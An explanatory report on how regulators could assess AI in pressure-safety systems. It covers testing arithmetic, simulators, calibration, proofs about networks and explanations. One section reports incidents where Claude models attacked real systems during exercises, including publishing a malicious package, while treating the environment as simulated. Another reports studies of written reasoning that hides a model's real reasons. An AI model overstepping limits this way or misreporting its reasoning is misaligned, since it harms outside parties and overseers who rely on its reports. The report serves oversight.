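During drilling, the pressure in the well has to stay high enough that gas can't enter from the rock and low enough that the rock doesn't crack. In managed pressure drilling, a backup that fully opened the valve on the returning mud, as the vessel's backup opens its outlet, could let more gas in, while closing the valve could crack the rock. A filter would need to enforce both a minimum and a maximum pressure, and if the two are close together, even a small sensor error could leave no command that is certain to be safe.

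Closing the well at the blowout preventer keeps the gas from reaching the rig, but trapped gas can continue to rise, and the pressure under the closed valves can grow until the rock fractures. The crew still has to bring the gas out in a controlled way. Safe Influx's automatic sequence ends once the well is closed, so a regulator would have to assess separately who or what manages the pressure after that.

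At a carbon dioxide storage site, pressure continues to spread through the rock after the operator stops injecting, and it can keep rising at a distant fault. By the time a filter detects that the fault is near its limit, stopping injection may be too late.

The filter probably can't measure the pressure at the fault either. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI*, point out that people observe underground conditions only indirectly, so several models can fit the same data. One model might put the fault 20 bar below the pressure at which it would slip, and another only 5 bar below, even though both match every reading from the wells. A cautious filter would assume the 5 bar margin. Xiao and colleagues recommend that a system facing this much ambiguity defer the decision, ask for more measurements or refer the decision to people.

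Storage operators usually have more time to act than drilling crews do. Their regulator could let an AI adjust injection within a narrow range and limit how much it may change the rate each month, so that new pressure and seismic data arrive before the next increase.

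## What testing and mathematical proof can establish in advance

A storage operator may have time to let an AI make small changes and watch the results, but on most pressure equipment, engineers must gather the evidence before switching the AI on. They can test the AI in many trial emergencies and count its failures, though the results apply only to similar conditions. They can also prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen, as long as the plant matches the mathematical description used in the proof.

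### How many tests are enough

Suppose a company wants to show that a learned shutdown function on the example vessel has a PFD below 0.01, which SIL 2 requires. If the true PFD is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the company needs so many tests that a function with a PFD of exactly 0.01 would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

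(1 − 0.01)^*n* ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 299. The required number grows tenfold with each SIL.

| Target | PFD below | Tests needed, with no failures | Time needed at one real demand a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 29 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 299 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 2,995 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 29,956 years |

A company with 100 identical vessels could collect 299 real demands in about three years, but only if all the vessels ran the same version of the network and faced similar emergencies. A single failure raises the requirement for SIL 2 from 299 tests to 473. If the developers retrain the network to correct that failure, they have a new network and must restart the count from zero. They also need new tests, because a network retrained on the old ones may have learned only to pass them.

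The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Feeding a fixed network the same recorded surge 299 times amounts to one test. Representativeness matters even more, because the network that misses the 5% of demands that fall on cold days would pass any number of mild-weather tests. Its chance of passing 299 representative tests is less than one in four million.

### What a simulator has to get right

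Because real emergencies are rare, nearly all the tests have to be run in a simulator, which can run thousands of surges overnight. The tests can stand in for real emergencies only if the simulator produces the right mix of them, the simulated vessel responds as the real one would, and the simulated sensors and valves have realistic faults and delays. A network that copes well when a valve moves instantly may act too late when the valve takes 20 seconds.

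The part of reality that the simulator leaves out puts a ceiling on what the tests can show. Suppose the network passes 2,995 simulated tests, which supports a PFD below 0.001 for the kinds of emergency in the simulator. If 2% of real emergencies are of some other kind, the network might fail in all of them. The company can then claim only that the PFD is below

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 ≈ 0.021

which is SIL 1. A million more simulated tests would not bring this below 0.02. The 2% is also the hardest number to estimate, because it includes emergencies that nobody thought of. A simulation of the Merrimack Valley regulators would have revealed the danger only if someone had thought to disconnect the old main with the signal pipes still attached.

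The Darmstadt simulator came close to the plant's records on total gas and electricity, yet it ranked the two controllers wrongly on cost. Menke and colleagues warn that agreement with observations can hide errors in how a model represents the underlying process. They recommend judging fast learned substitutes for simulators by the decisions they support, for example by whether they rank control strategies correctly and flag when the pressure will exceed a limit. Average error is a poor guide because a model that is nearly perfect on quiet days could miss most of the peaks and still be wrong by only half a bar on average.

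A company may also be unable to tell from good test scores how its controller will behave in untested conditions. The ambiguity that Xiao and colleagues describe underground can affect a controller too. Three networks trained from different random starting points might all close the inlet at 100 bar in every test, but on a day colder than any in the records, one might wait until 106 bar. Comparing several such networks is an extra check that takes little effort. If they disagree, the data do not determine what the network should do. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks learned from the same records.

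### AI agents in simulated tests

A fixed network that reads only pressures and temperatures gives the same command in the simulator and in the plant if it receives the same numbers. An agent built on a language model may not, because its behaviour can also depend on instructions, file names and error messages, some of which may indicate whether the plant is real.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers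 reran it from points in the record and strengthened that evidence, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic then recreated the first situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about inferring their behaviour on real systems from the 30% figure.

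A regulator would have the same trouble with an agent tested on a simulated vessel. If the agent ignored a pressure limit in 30% of runs, the real rate might be lower because the agent is more careful with real equipment, or it might be about the same. The regulator couldn't use this figure, or even a perfect score, in the formula for test numbers, because nobody would know whether the tests were representative. An agent could also mistake real operation for a test. Plants hold emergency drills, and an agent told that it is in one might still have a live connection to the valves.

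These incidents can't be used to estimate how often industrial agents fail. The models had instructions to carry out cyberattacks, their usual safeguards were off, and Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. For a regulator, it matters more that Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal this behaviour. The company had never run an exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. It says that building tests representative of real use is an open research problem. Until that problem is solved, limits that hold whatever the agent does deserve much more weight than its score in a simulator.

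### Shifting conditions and calibrated forecasts

Even a representative test can go out of date through distribution shift, when conditions in use differ from those in the model's training or test data. A new raw material, a replacement sensor or an unusually cold winter can cause this. A learned controller can also cause it by changing the operating conditions. If the operators always held the example vessel near 80 bar and the AI moves it to 90 to save energy, most of the old records no longer reflect how the vessel is run.

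A particular concern with models that advise is whether their stated probabilities stay accurate. A model is calibrated if these match what happens, so that when it gives a 70% chance of reaching 90 bar, the pressure gets there about 70% of the time. Menke and colleagues describe a hypothetical overconfident model whose 90% ranges contain the true pressure only 60% of the time. If the misses fall equally above and below the range, the pressure exceeds the top of the range 20% of the time instead of the expected 5%. An operator who raised the inflow until the top of the range reached a limit of 98 bar would then exceed that limit four times as often as planned.

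Conformal prediction is a way of correcting such ranges. In its simplest form, the company takes 99 past cases that it did not use in training, measures how far each forecast was from the true pressure, and lists these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 4 bar, every future forecast gets a range of 4 bar either way. If the next case comes from the same conditions as those 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 errors, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest and the range contains the true pressure.

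The method doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular pattern, and it works even for a model that nobody can explain. But it requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Plant data often don't meet this condition. Readings a minute apart are nearly the same, so 99 of them from one afternoon contain far less information than 99 from different months. Equipment also ages, which can change the distribution of its readings. Menke and colleagues note that distribution shift can invalidate the guarantee.

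The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. Suppose the example vessel spends 95% of its time in ordinary operation and 5% close to its limit:

| Condition | Share of time | Ranges that contain the true pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operation | 95% | 94% |
| Close to the limit | 5% | 14% |
| Overall | 100% | 90% |

The overall figure is exactly what the company promised, but the ranges are nearly useless at the only time they affect safety. This is quite likely in practice, because models tend to be most accurate where they have the most data, and plants avoid running near their limits.

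The company can calibrate conformal prediction separately for the dangerous condition, using only past cases from close to the limit. It then needs at least nine such cases for a 90% range, 99 for a 99% range and 999 for a 99.9% range. A vessel that approaches its limit ten times a year would take about a century to supply 999, so conformal prediction is limited by much the same shortage of rare events as ordinary testing.

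Some settings produce evidence faster than others. According to Menke and colleagues, an underground hydrogen store goes through cycles of injection and withdrawal that last from a week to a season, and each cycle lets operators check the forecasts again. At a carbon dioxide store, operators can compare pressure forecasts with measurements during injection, but no trial can last long enough to show whether the gas will stay underground for centuries. Building physical laws into the model helps when data are scarce, but a model that conserves mass perfectly can still be badly calibrated when conditions change.

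Menke and colleagues therefore want models tested under deliberately changed conditions, including missing sensors and difficult but physically plausible scenarios. During use, the system should detect when it has left its validity domain and fall back on a trusted simulator. That would be practical for a storage operator with weeks to decide, but on the example vessel the fallback would have to be a conventional controller or the shutdown.

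### Proving a property of a neural network

A proof can cover every input in a range, including combinations that nobody thought to test. A very small network is enough to show how. Suppose one controls the outlet valve on the example vessel and receives the pressure *P* in bar and the rate of rise *R* in bar a minute, with a steady or falling pressure counted as zero. It has two internal units, *A* and *B*:

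*A* = *P* + 2*R* − 84, or zero if that is negative

*B* = *P* − *R* − 92, or zero if that is negative

valve opening (%) = 26 + 4*A* − 2*B*

Anything above 100% means fully open. In a real network, training would have produced these numbers, and there would be many more of them.

As in the safety filter example, the inflow adds 6 bar a minute with the outlet shut. Each 10% of valve opening removes 1 bar a minute, so the pressure falls when the valve is more than 60% open. The company wants to prove that the network always opens the valve that far when the pressure is between 95 and 98 bar.

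The verification program works with ranges instead of single readings. Between 95 and 98 bar, whatever the rate of rise, *A* is at least 11 and *B* is at most 6. The opening is therefore at least 26 + 44 − 12 = 58%, which is not enough to prove the claim. The true minimum is higher, because *A* is smallest at 95 bar and *B* is largest at 98, and the pressure can't be both at once. So the program splits the range. From 95 to 96.5 bar, *B* is at most 4.5 and the opening is at least 61%. From 96.5 to 98 bar, *A* is at least 12.5 and the opening is at least 64%. This proves the claim for every pressure between 95 and 98 bar.

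The proof so far covers only the network. To draw a conclusion about the vessel, the company also has to account for how the vessel behaves. Suppose the network sets the valve every 20 seconds. From any pressure below 95 bar, even a fully closed outlet lets the pressure rise by only 2 bar before the next decision, so it stays below 97. Between 95 and 98 bar, the pressure always falls. A vessel that starts below 98 bar will therefore never go above 98, however long it runs, which no number of tests could have established.

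But the conclusion depends on every assumption about the vessel. If the inflow surges to 8 bar a minute, the valve must open 80% to hold the pressure, and at a steady 95 bar the network opens it only 64%. If the sensor reads 5 bar low, the proof limits the true pressure to 103 bar, which is above the shutdown setting. If the valve sticks, the proof sets no limit on the pressure. The mathematics about the network is still correct in each case. A regulator reviewing such a proof should probably spend most of the time on the list of assumptions, which is short enough for an engineer to check against the plant.

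Size is the other restriction. Halving the range of one input gives two cases to check, but halving the ranges of 20 inputs gives over a million, any of which may need further splits. Practical programs split only where they need to, yet in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units. In 2017, researchers proved properties of an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks had 300 units each. Later programs have handled image-recognition networks with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that small changes to one particular picture don't change the answer, which establishes little about other pictures.

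A pressure controller that reads a handful of sensors may need only a small network, so a company can decide at the start to use one small enough to verify. Language models are much larger, and nobody has a mathematical definition of which sentences count as safe advice to an operator, so it isn't clear what a proof would have to show.

### Repeatable output and safe output

According to the IET, conventional safety arguments rely on proving that a system is deterministic and that it behaves safely across all its functions. A system can have either property without the other, though people often confuse the two. The small network above would still be deterministic if training had produced a 6 in place of the 26, but it would then open the valve only 44% at a steady 95 bar. A controller that picked an opening at random between 70% and 80% would not be repeatable, but it would satisfy the same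 proof between 95 and 98 bar.

Language models can respond differently to identical inputs, partly because developers build in randomness. With the randomness switched off, the software always adds the most probable next piece of text, but outputs can still differ because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can slightly change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A server that handles many users' requests together may change the order between runs. If two pieces of text are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the software picks, and all the text that follows may differ.

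Agents add to this variation because they act in many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of going differently, two runs will match completely only about 60% of the time. The supplier may also update the model without the plant's knowledge. Companies can reduce these differences by keeping the model version, software and hardware fixed, which is worthwhile because it lets an investigator replay what happened.

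Variation also means that more test runs are needed. A fixed network needs only one run of each scenario, since a second run would give the same result. But if a language model gives dangerous advice in 5% of runs of a scenario, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. The company would need 59 runs without dangerous advice to be 95% confident that the rate for that scenario is below 5%, and it would then have to do the same for every other scenario.

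### AI that helps only with the design

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by using AI only while designing the system, at levels B1 and B2 in TR 5469. The AI writes or checks the control program, engineers approve it, and the plant runs fixed logic with no AI connected. The regulator then assesses a conventional program, and if someone can show the program is correct, how the AI arrived at it matters much less.

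For the simplest logic, a computer can test every possible input. If the pressure sensor sends a 16-bit number, there are 65,536 possible readings, and it can check the 100-bar rule on all of them almost instantly. Three such sensors have about 281 trillion combinations of readings, which would take nearly nine years to check at a million per second. Timers and reset buttons add more combinations. Formal verification replaces this testing with a mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification for all inputs, and a separate program checks each step of the proof.

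Until recently, mathematically verifying a program took experts years, so companies did it for very few programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports the volume in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions the processor runs, so they also cover mistakes introduced by the software that translates the program into those instructions.

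RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, explains the method. The libraries already had automated tests that run a program on many varied inputs to see if it crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Where it found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, so ordinary tests could easily have missed it for years.

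Nobody could read 180 million lines, and the AI that wrote them can make mistakes. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that these mistakes do little harm, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written the core of Lean, a widely used proof checker, several times in different programming languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

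Proving that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. Suppose a company proves that its program closes the inlet whenever the reading exceeds 100 bar. If the sensor fails and sends zero, the program leaves the inlet open without violating the specification. The company should also have required the inlet to close when the signal is lost or implausible, and to stay closed until a person resets it. Metz observes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write down how the software should behave before an AI can verify it, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

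An experiment by Anthropic shows how much finding bugs depends on having the right requirement. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of software containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When the model reasoned informally about whether the code was correct, without a proof checker, it found all 21 bugs if the researchers supplied the rule and only eight if it had to work out the rule from the code. When it reviewed the code as an agent, it found 20 with the rules and 11 without.

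These were bugs in compression, image and database software, and control programs may be easier or harder. The result is still a good reason not to let an AI infer the requirements for a shutdown from the program it is checking. If a programmer had typed 1,000 bar instead of 100, the AI might conclude that 1,000 was the intended setting and prove that the program follows it. An AI that writes both the specification and the program could put the same misunderstanding into both, and the proof would succeed despite the error. The specification should come from the plant's hazard analysis, and an engineer who understands the vessel should approve it. For a function as small as the 100-bar rule, the specification may be a page long.

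The libraries also differ from plant equipment, which limits how far their proofs apply to it. RBC-Ukraine reports that the guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof, and only programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor in a modelled Linux environment. A proof that a program won't crash is useful for a safety controller, but it doesn't show that the valve will close at the right pressure. To prove that, engineers would need to model the controller's timing and its connections to sensors and valves, and the proof would depend on that model just as the network's proof depended on the inflow.

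A proof that software is correct may need updating even when the software has not changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code that Ochem, an executive at the software-tools company AdaCore, had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was the same, but newer versions of the proving software could no longer complete the proof, and Ochem did not have the days needed to update it. Ochem gave the job to an AI agent, which could use the specifications and explanations already written into the code. Plants keep control systems for decades, so updating proofs could be a practical use for AI that does not involve controlling equipment.

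Using AI only at design time loses some of the benefits companies want from learned controllers. The controller at Yokkaichi saves steam by responding continuously to changes in waste heat and weather, and fixed logic may not capture all of those responses. A partial substitute is to have the AI find good valve settings in a simulator and store them in a table. A table covering 20 pressure levels and 20 rates of pressure rise has 400 entries, and engineers can check every one against the vessel's limits. Each extra sensor with 20 levels makes the table 20 times larger, so the approach suits simple equipment best.

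The arrangement also works only if the AI is absent from the plant. An agent that writes control code may run on an engineer's computer, which may be connected to the controllers for loading new programs. In Anthropic's incidents, the models' instructions described an isolated system, but the system was not isolated. A company that relies on design-time use should therefore physically separate the engineers' network from the controllers' network and have a person carry the approved program across. Before loading the program, that person can check that the file is identical to the one the engineers verified.

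## Explaining an AI decision

Tests and proofs give evidence about a controller before anyone switches it on. Once it is running, people will also ask why it opened a valve or raised a warning. Engineers can answer by showing a readable formula, estimating how much each input contributed to the output, working out what would have changed the decision, or providing a language model's written reasoning. Any of these explanations can sound right but be wrong, and even an accurate one can be useless to the person who receives it.

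### What operators, investigators and regulators need

If the pressure in the example vessel is heading for 90 bar, the operator needs to know what to do, how long there is to do it and how uncertain the AI's forecast is. An investigator needs to know the cause, including which readings led to a command and whether different readings would have prevented it. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system mainly needs to know the conditions in which it stops being reliable, and has less use for the reasons behind one command. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, a presentation for Havtil, Bergh similarly asks that people understand when a system will and won't work, and that companies tailor it to each kind of user.

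For urgent decisions, Markussen and colleagues recommend showing a few essential readings and a short description of the suggested action. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display like this. It always shows the most likely diagnosis and whether the plant's readings match the conditions for starting the relevant procedure. Operators can open a list of other possible diagnoses with confidence levels, the readings behind them, checks for faulty sensors and the time left before the reactor trips. On the example vessel, the operator has five minutes between the alarm and the shutdown, so the time left probably belongs on the main screen. The paper covers only the design and building of the display, so it doesn't show whether operators make better decisions with it.

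### A controller simple enough to read

The most direct explanation of a controller is a formula short enough to read. Suppose one sets the example vessel's outlet valve from the pressure *P* in bar, the inflow *F* in tonnes an hour and the gas temperature *T* in °C:

valve opening (%) = 60 + 2 × (*P* − 80) + 1 × (*F* − 60) + 0.5 × (*T* − 20)

In normal conditions, with a pressure of 80 bar, an inflow of 60 tonnes an hour and a temperature of 20°C, the valve is 60% open. If the pressure is 86 bar, the inflow is 70 tonnes an hour and the temperature is 16°C, the valve is 60 + 12 + 10 − 2 = 80% open. An engineer can see that each extra bar opens the valve by two percentage points, and can work out what the controller would do on a day colder than any in the records.

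The formula shows exactly how the output is calculated, but not whether the calculation suits the vessel. The temperature term might exist only because the plant happened to produce less on the cold days in the training data. An engineer can see the 0.5 and question it, but needs to know the process to realise that it is wrong. Formulas also become harder to understand as they get longer. In principle, a formula with 300 terms can still be inspected in full, but few people could predict its output.

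### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Attribution methods calculate how much each input moved an output from its baseline value. For the linear controller, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the input's difference from the baseline. With normal conditions as the baseline, the pressure adds 12 percentage points to the valve opening, the inflow adds 10 and the temperature subtracts 2, which accounts for the rise from 60% to 80%.

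The answer depends on the baseline. Suppose that ten minutes earlier the pressure was 85 bar, the inflow was 60 and the temperature was already 16°C, so the valve was 68% open. It has since opened another 12 percentage points, 10 because of the inflow and 2 because of the pressure. The pressure is the main reason in the comparison with normal conditions, but an operator who wants to know why the valve has just moved needs this second comparison, in which the main reason is the inflow.

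Now suppose the company adds a second pressure sensor that always gives the same reading as the first. During training, any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data equally well, so training could produce any of these controllers:

| Weight on sensor 1 | Weight on sensor 2 | Credit to sensor 1 | Credit to sensor 2 | Opening when both read 86 bar | Opening if sensor 1 wrongly reads 81 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
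| 2 | 0 | +12 | 0 | 80% | 70% |
| 1 | 1 | +6 | +6 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | −1 | +18 | −6 | 80% | 65% |

All three open the valve by the same amount when the sensors agree, but the credit shows how far the valve would close if one sensor failed.

Attribution methods can also disagree about a single controller. The controller in the first row does not use sensor 2, so sensor 2 gets no credit if an engineer changes each reading separately. SHAP, a widely used family of methods from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the readings could become known. Some versions fill in the unknown readings with values that usually accompany the known ones. In these versions, once sensor 2 is known to read 86, sensor 1 must also read 86, so sensor 2 gets all 12 points when it comes first. Sensor 1 gets all 12 when it comes first, so each sensor averages 6.

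Both calculations are correct, but the even split describes the information in the readings, while the other result describes the controller. An investigator who suspects a sensor fault needs the result that describes the controller, and should ask the supplier which one the software calculates.

Credit is also hard to interpret when inputs act together. Suppose another controller adds 0.2 × (*P* − 80) × (*F* − 60) points to the valve opening. When the pressure is 5 bar above normal and the inflow is 10 tonnes an hour above normal, this adds 10 points, and SHAP credits 5 to each input. If the inflow had been normal, the valve would have opened 10 points less, although a reader might infer from the SHAP credit that the difference would be only 5.

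### Explaining a recommended pressure

Some industrial software recommends a pressure by searching for the setting that comes closest to production targets, so there is no single formula to read. Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, apply attribution to a machine that crushes ore between two rollers under hydraulic pressure. Their method compares the conditions before and after a change in the recommendation:

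credit to an input = change in the input × average sensitivity of the recommended pressure to that input

The software averages each sensitivity along a path from the old conditions to the new ones. It can calculate the sensitivities without repeating the search because, at the best setting, a tiny change in pressure doesn't improve the result. When an input changes slightly, the best setting must move just far enough to make this true again.

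In one example, with figures altered for confidentiality, the recommended pressure fell from 125 to 122 bar. The operator had allowed a slightly coarser product, which lowered the recommendation by about 3.5 bar, while coarser incoming ore raised it by about 0.5 bar. Calculating these contributions took about eight seconds. A standard method that repeats the search many times took six minutes and gave nearly the same values. The agreement is good evidence that the fast method calculates attributions correctly, but it doesn't show that the underlying model of the machine is right.

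The method works only when the recommended setting lies inside the operating limits. Suppose conventional logic caps the outlet valve at 60% while the linear controller outputs 80%. A small change in pressure then doesn't move the valve, and the correct explanation for its setting is the cap. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026) describes a system that covers such cases by also using numbers that measure how strongly each limit constrains the controller.

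Two process engineers and a specialist in the machine told Darm and colleagues informally that the explanations were helpful, but they skipped the breakdown and looked for the recommendation. They also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar", and one could not follow the section on SHAP values. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory workers and AI, likewise concludes that attributions make sense to data scientists but operators can rarely act on them.

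### What would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome. Suppose the plant's software warns the operator whenever the linear controller commands a valve opening of 90% or more. In the conditions above it commands 80%, so there is no warning. With the other inputs unchanged, either a pressure of 91 bar or an inflow of 80 tonnes an hour would have triggered one. An investigator can check both by running a saved copy of the controller, even if nobody understands how it works inside.

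But the software may accept a change in its inputs that is impossible in the plant. An inflow of 80 tonnes an hour would soon raise the pressure too, so the two inputs would not change separately for long. Many counterfactuals are possible, and which is the smallest depends on how the software weighs a one-bar change in pressure against a change of one tonne an hour in inflow. A counterfactual about the controller also doesn't explain how the operator could have kept the pressure below 91 bar.

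Explaining why a controller did not act differently requires a simulator. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a learned controller for four connected water tanks, such as why it did not act more cautiously. Language models interpret the question, choose an explanation method and, if necessary, write code for the alternative strategy. The system then simulates both strategies and compares the results. It chose the correct method for 96.7% of questions. This figure measures how well the system understood the questions, not how accurate its answers were, and the answers can only be as accurate as the simulator.

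*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) says that developers have applied counterfactuals to learned controllers only in simplified settings such as grid puzzles and Atari games. This overlooks the water tanks, although those were also simulated.

Counterfactuals can also show engineers how to repair a controller. *Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2025) searches for the smallest change in a conventional controller's settings that makes it meet requirements for speed, accuracy and overshoot. The search stays close to settings that have been safe in the past, because large experiments could make gas flow backwards through the compressor and damage the machine. The method assumes that the compressor has not changed since the historical data were recorded, and the evidence that the method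 works comes from simulations.

### Written reasoning from a language model

In the ore-crushing example, a language model only puts numbers from other software into words, so an engineer can check the text against the numbers. When an agent built on a language model makes the decision itself, the usual explanation is its chain of thought, the text it generates before answering. That text may leave out the actual reasons, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided.

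Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests of faithfulness, such as inserting a mistake into the model's written reasoning or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the written steps.

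In another test, researchers put a hint in the question. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), studies from 2023 and 2025 found that models frequently follow such a hint without mentioning it. On the example vessel, the previous shift might leave a note blaming a high reading on a faulty sensor. An agent could rely on the note when it advises the operator to wait, but mention only the steady inflow in its written reasoning. An investigator who read it would have no reason to check the note.

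Studies of models' internal calculations support the same conclusion. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced these calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, and found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to justify an answer it had been given.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites 2025 findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. An agent's reasoning is therefore probably more informative for a long task, such as finding which valves isolate part of a gas network, than for a quick judgement that a reading looks normal. But a model can keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer.

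It is unclear whether larger models are more faithful, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* summarise the earlier research in opposite ways. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning can appear faithful and still omit factors a monitor would need, and that this varies sharply between model families. A regulator should therefore not assume that good results for one supplier's model apply to another's, or to the next version of the same model.

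*Position* (2026), a paper on consistency in language models, describes a test that an investigator could use. The investigator changes the factor described as decisive in the model's reasoning and runs the model again. If an agent wrote that it advised cutting the inflow because the inflow was rising, it should give different advice when the inflow is steady. The plant must have kept the exact model and inputs, and the investigator would need to repeat each run because the answers can vary. If the advice changes as expected, the stated reason probably mattered, but the agent could still have had other reasons that it did not write down.

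The investigator may not have the model's original reasoning. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of it. A company that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should find out whether it will receive the original reasoning or a summary before it buys a model.

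### Do explanations improve decisions?

The most relevant evidence comes from a study of 14 control-room operators at a copper producer and a paper-pulp mill in Sweden. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the operators a dashboard showing a forecast of a key process measurement and how important each sensor was to that forecast. The researchers then hid a new forecast and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. Only 4 of the 13 operators in the reported results relied on the explanations. The others made their predictions in their usual way, using the sensors they normally look at.

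*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports worrying misunderstandings in interviews from the same project. Operators who knew less about AI commonly thought the important sensors caused the forecast change. Most participants thought the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the results, and a few thought it could act directly on the process, although it could only make forecasts. Some also mistook bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts for the range in which the process should stay. An operator of the example vessel who made that mistake with a forecast range of 78 to 94 bar would consider 94 bar acceptable, even though the alarm sounds at 90 bar.

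The operators had never seen the dashboard before, and for safety reasons they used it outside the control room. Training might correct many of these errors. The results still give a regulator good reason to ask operators what they think a display means, as well as whether they like it.

Explanations have worked much better in factory inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory. Workers each checked 200 product images for defects, for a total of 9,600 checks. They all saw the same AI quality scores, but a randomly assigned group also saw heatmaps marking where the AI had located possible defects. Average accuracy, with faulty and faultless products weighted equally, was 88.6% without the heatmaps and 96.3% with them. The AI alone scored 95.6%. Workers with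 heatmaps also overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, compared with 86.4% for the other group.

The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heatmaps raised the radiologists' accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%, mainly because they accepted more of the AI's correct answers. But they overruled only 50.8% of its errors with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without.

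One likely reason for the difference is that a factory worker can compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless product and see whether a part is missing, whereas a shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge. On a pressure vessel, an explanation would be most useful if it pointed to something the operator could check separately, such as a rising inflow on another meter.

Palod and colleagues tested explanations that people could not easily check. They divided high-school graduates into five groups of 25. Each person judged eight AI answers to difficult mathematics and science problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the study's published accuracy figures.

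| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuaded people whether or not the answer was correct. The full reasoning greatly increased acceptance of correct answers but barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Of the answers people accepted, the share that were wrong was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. Each group had only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. Showing arguments on both sides gave the most balanced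 result and would be worth testing with plant operators who have time to read them.

Other studies measured trust or confidence as well as performance, and the two don't always move together:

- In Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI of high, medium or low accuracy. Explanations improved both performance and trust, but people did not trust the accurate AI significantly more than the inaccurate one.
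- *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found no significant improvement when 159 people with basic knowledge of explainable AI handled alerts with SHAP attributions.
- In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), which used loan decisions, the average trust rating rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with interactive ones.
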